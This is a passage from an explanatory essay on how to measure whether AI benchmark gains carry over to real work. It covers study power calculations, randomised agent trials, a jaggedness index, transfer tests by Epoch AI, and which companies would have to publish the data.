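| 5 | 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | 8 |

Testing five models instead of two saves little time, because models from the middle of the period add little information about the slope. Testing five models at the start and five at the end would be more efficient, taking about 14 months even with new tasks each time. The last column may be optimistic, because METR writes that the errors are only "a bit smaller" when it compares models on the same tasks. The calculation also assumes that models lie exactly on their trend lines, but real models from different companies scatter around them.

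Grading the same output by two standards removes still more error, because a lucky run raises both grades and partly cancels out when they are compared. If this removed half of the variance that remains in the last column, a ten-model study would take 8 months instead of 11. But the study would then measure only the gap between two standards for the same work, and comparing benchmarks with messier work would still require different tasks.

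A study that stops when the expected difference is two standard errors will miss a real difference about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, multiply every figure in the table by about 1.4, so 32 months becomes 45 and 11 becomes about 16. The time needed depends even more on the true difference in rates. The simple two-date comparison would need only 16 months if performance on real work had stopped improving altogether, but 80 months if it doubled every five months instead of eight.

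Finding no widening in the gap is therefore evidence for a lag only if the confidence interval is narrow. After two years, the simple study could find no growth in the gap and still be consistent with the gap shrinking by as much as two doublings a year or growing by as much as two.

Researchers can avoid this wait by giving a new panel of tasks to old models as well as new ones and having the same experts grade all the work together. With models from the past 32 months, even the simplest design could produce a result as soon as the grading was finished, and the experts' standard would have no time to drift. This works only if companies keep old models available and the panel includes tasks easy enough for those models to do sometimes, because a horizon can't be estimated for a model that fails every task.

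### Assigning tasks at random

A panel shows what models can do on their own, but organisations care about what their staff and AI agents finish together. Company records are a poor guide to the trend because users choose which tasks to delegate. METR has begun estimating time savings by automatically analysing transcripts of coding agents. This is much cheaper than a trial, but transcripts also include only the tasks people chose to give an agent.

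Random assignment removes that choice. Each week, a team would list all its upcoming tasks and write down what would count as finishing each one. A computer would then randomly assign each task to an older or newer agent, without telling the user which. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the design avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second developer trial. Researchers would count each task under the agent it was first assigned to, even if the user gave up on the agent and finished the task by hand.

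The researchers could also randomise the process. The following invented results give the number of tasks that similar teams finish in a week.

| | Existing review process | Faster review process |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 20 | 24 |
| Newer agent | 21 | 36 |

The newer agent adds 12 tasks a week once reviews are faster, so slow reviews must have been hiding its improvement. Under the existing process, it looks hardly better than the older agent, as the stall account would predict. A stall would be more plausible if the newer agent had raised output only from 24 to 25 tasks a week under the faster process, though some other bottleneck could still be limiting output.

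The trial should measure how much time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing, because a count of their interventions can be misleading. METR expects that an agent that needs help half as often will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If interventions fell from ten a week to five but rose from 12 minutes each to 24, the user would save no time.

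### Profiles of strengths and weaknesses

A single measure of the gap between benchmarks and real work can hide differences between tasks, since one kind of office work could be catching up while another stands still. Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring jaggedness, by Morris and colleagues, would keep those differences visible. For each task, it subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation. It limits the result to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one superhuman skill does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks.

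The paper's worked example uses two tests and two versions of Google's Gemini.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index fell by about 0.6, so by this measure the newer model is smoother. But the mathematics test, AIME 2025, has only 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 14.25 correctly on average. A perfect score would come to 2.50, so mathematics had almost no room to rise, while visual reasoning had plenty. Morris and colleagues give these figures only to illustrate the method and have not yet estimated full profiles.

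The limit of 3 can create the same illusion on harder tests. If a model's mathematics rose from 2.5 to 4.5 while its office work rose from −1 to 1, both would have improved by 2 and the true spread would be unchanged. But with mathematics capped at 3, the index would fall from 1.75 to 1.0, and a steady lag would look like rapid catching up. The full profile is more useful than the index for telling the accounts apart. Researchers could plot each skill separately over several generations of models and see which lines have flattened.

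Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the profile from benchmarks with the one users experience. A difference could mean that the benchmark tasks are unrepresentative, which is the measurement account, or that users don't know how to get the model's best work. Giving the same users better training or software would help distinguish these explanations.

### Tests far from the training data

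The lag account depends heavily on skills carrying over from tasks that developers train on to tasks they don't. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) asks why scores on very different benchmarks rise together. Models may have some general ability that lifts all of them, or companies may work separately on every area that people test, for example by buying training data for each one. If the second explanation is right, models would fall behind on untested kinds of work, and no average of existing benchmarks could reveal it.

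Epoch AI has some evidence of transfer. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, which developers probably did not train on. In MirrorCode, where a model has to rebuild a large piece of software, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results count against the narrowest version of the stall account, in which models are good only at what they were trained on. However, a program can check both kinds of task. A stronger test would use unfamiliar work that is hard to check, and would rule out other causes of failure, such as a missing tool.

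A panel could also usefully test another of Epoch's questions, whether models can do almost anything if they think for long enough. Testers could give each model ten times the usual computing power and compare the gains on checkable and messy tasks. If performance on messy tasks levelled off much sooner, extra computing power would not close the gap, though better training still might.

The other is whether models learn from repeated attempts, as a new employee would. In Epoch's EBR-bench, a model plays a long, complicated board game repeatedly. Models start out reasonably well but have so far improved little or not at all with practice. A panel that gives each model only one attempt would miss both this weakness and any sudden change if a future model began to learn on the job.

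Epoch AI expects more tests of this sort to become repeated case studies, such as a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Running a café is much closer to a real job than a spreadsheet task is, but it produces one result at a time. Given the numbers above, a few cafés could show what a model can do long before they could show how fast models were improving.

### Who would have to publish the data?

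A moderate panel is affordable. With 100 tasks, ten models, and two experts who each spend half an hour on every output at $100 an hour, grading would cost $100,000. An AI judge might at best halve that. Building the tasks and timing people on them would add to the cost, and METR calls both "super expensive". Tests of how well models do AI research cost even more, because the models need large amounts of computing power for their experiments. A nonprofit would struggle to pay for such a study every few months, but a leading AI company could easily afford it.

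Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, because the companies hold the most relevant data and have commercial reasons to withhold it. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on them. That is a useful minimum, but readers still cannot redo the analysis.

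Companies could publish much of what outsiders need while revealing little about their methods. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could report success counts for each model version by type and length of task, along with the number of unclear outcomes and the human time spent on repairs. They would have to use the same grader for every report, or regrade a sample of old work whenever they changed graders. They could also let an independent group run a private panel of tasks on their unreleased models and publish only the totals.

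Benchmark owners would also have to be more open. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had recently reviewed as of October, four did not provide enough information for a verdict. Openness need not spoil a test. Epoch, for example, publishes full records of many of its runs, including every answer and how it was scored, behind a check that keeps out bots that collect training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes records only for the ten public questions.

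Some of the missing data would be easy to release. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the information needed to check whether stronger engineers set the completion times for the harder tasks. METR could provide it by listing anonymous engineers and the tasks each attempted, without revealing what the tasks contain.
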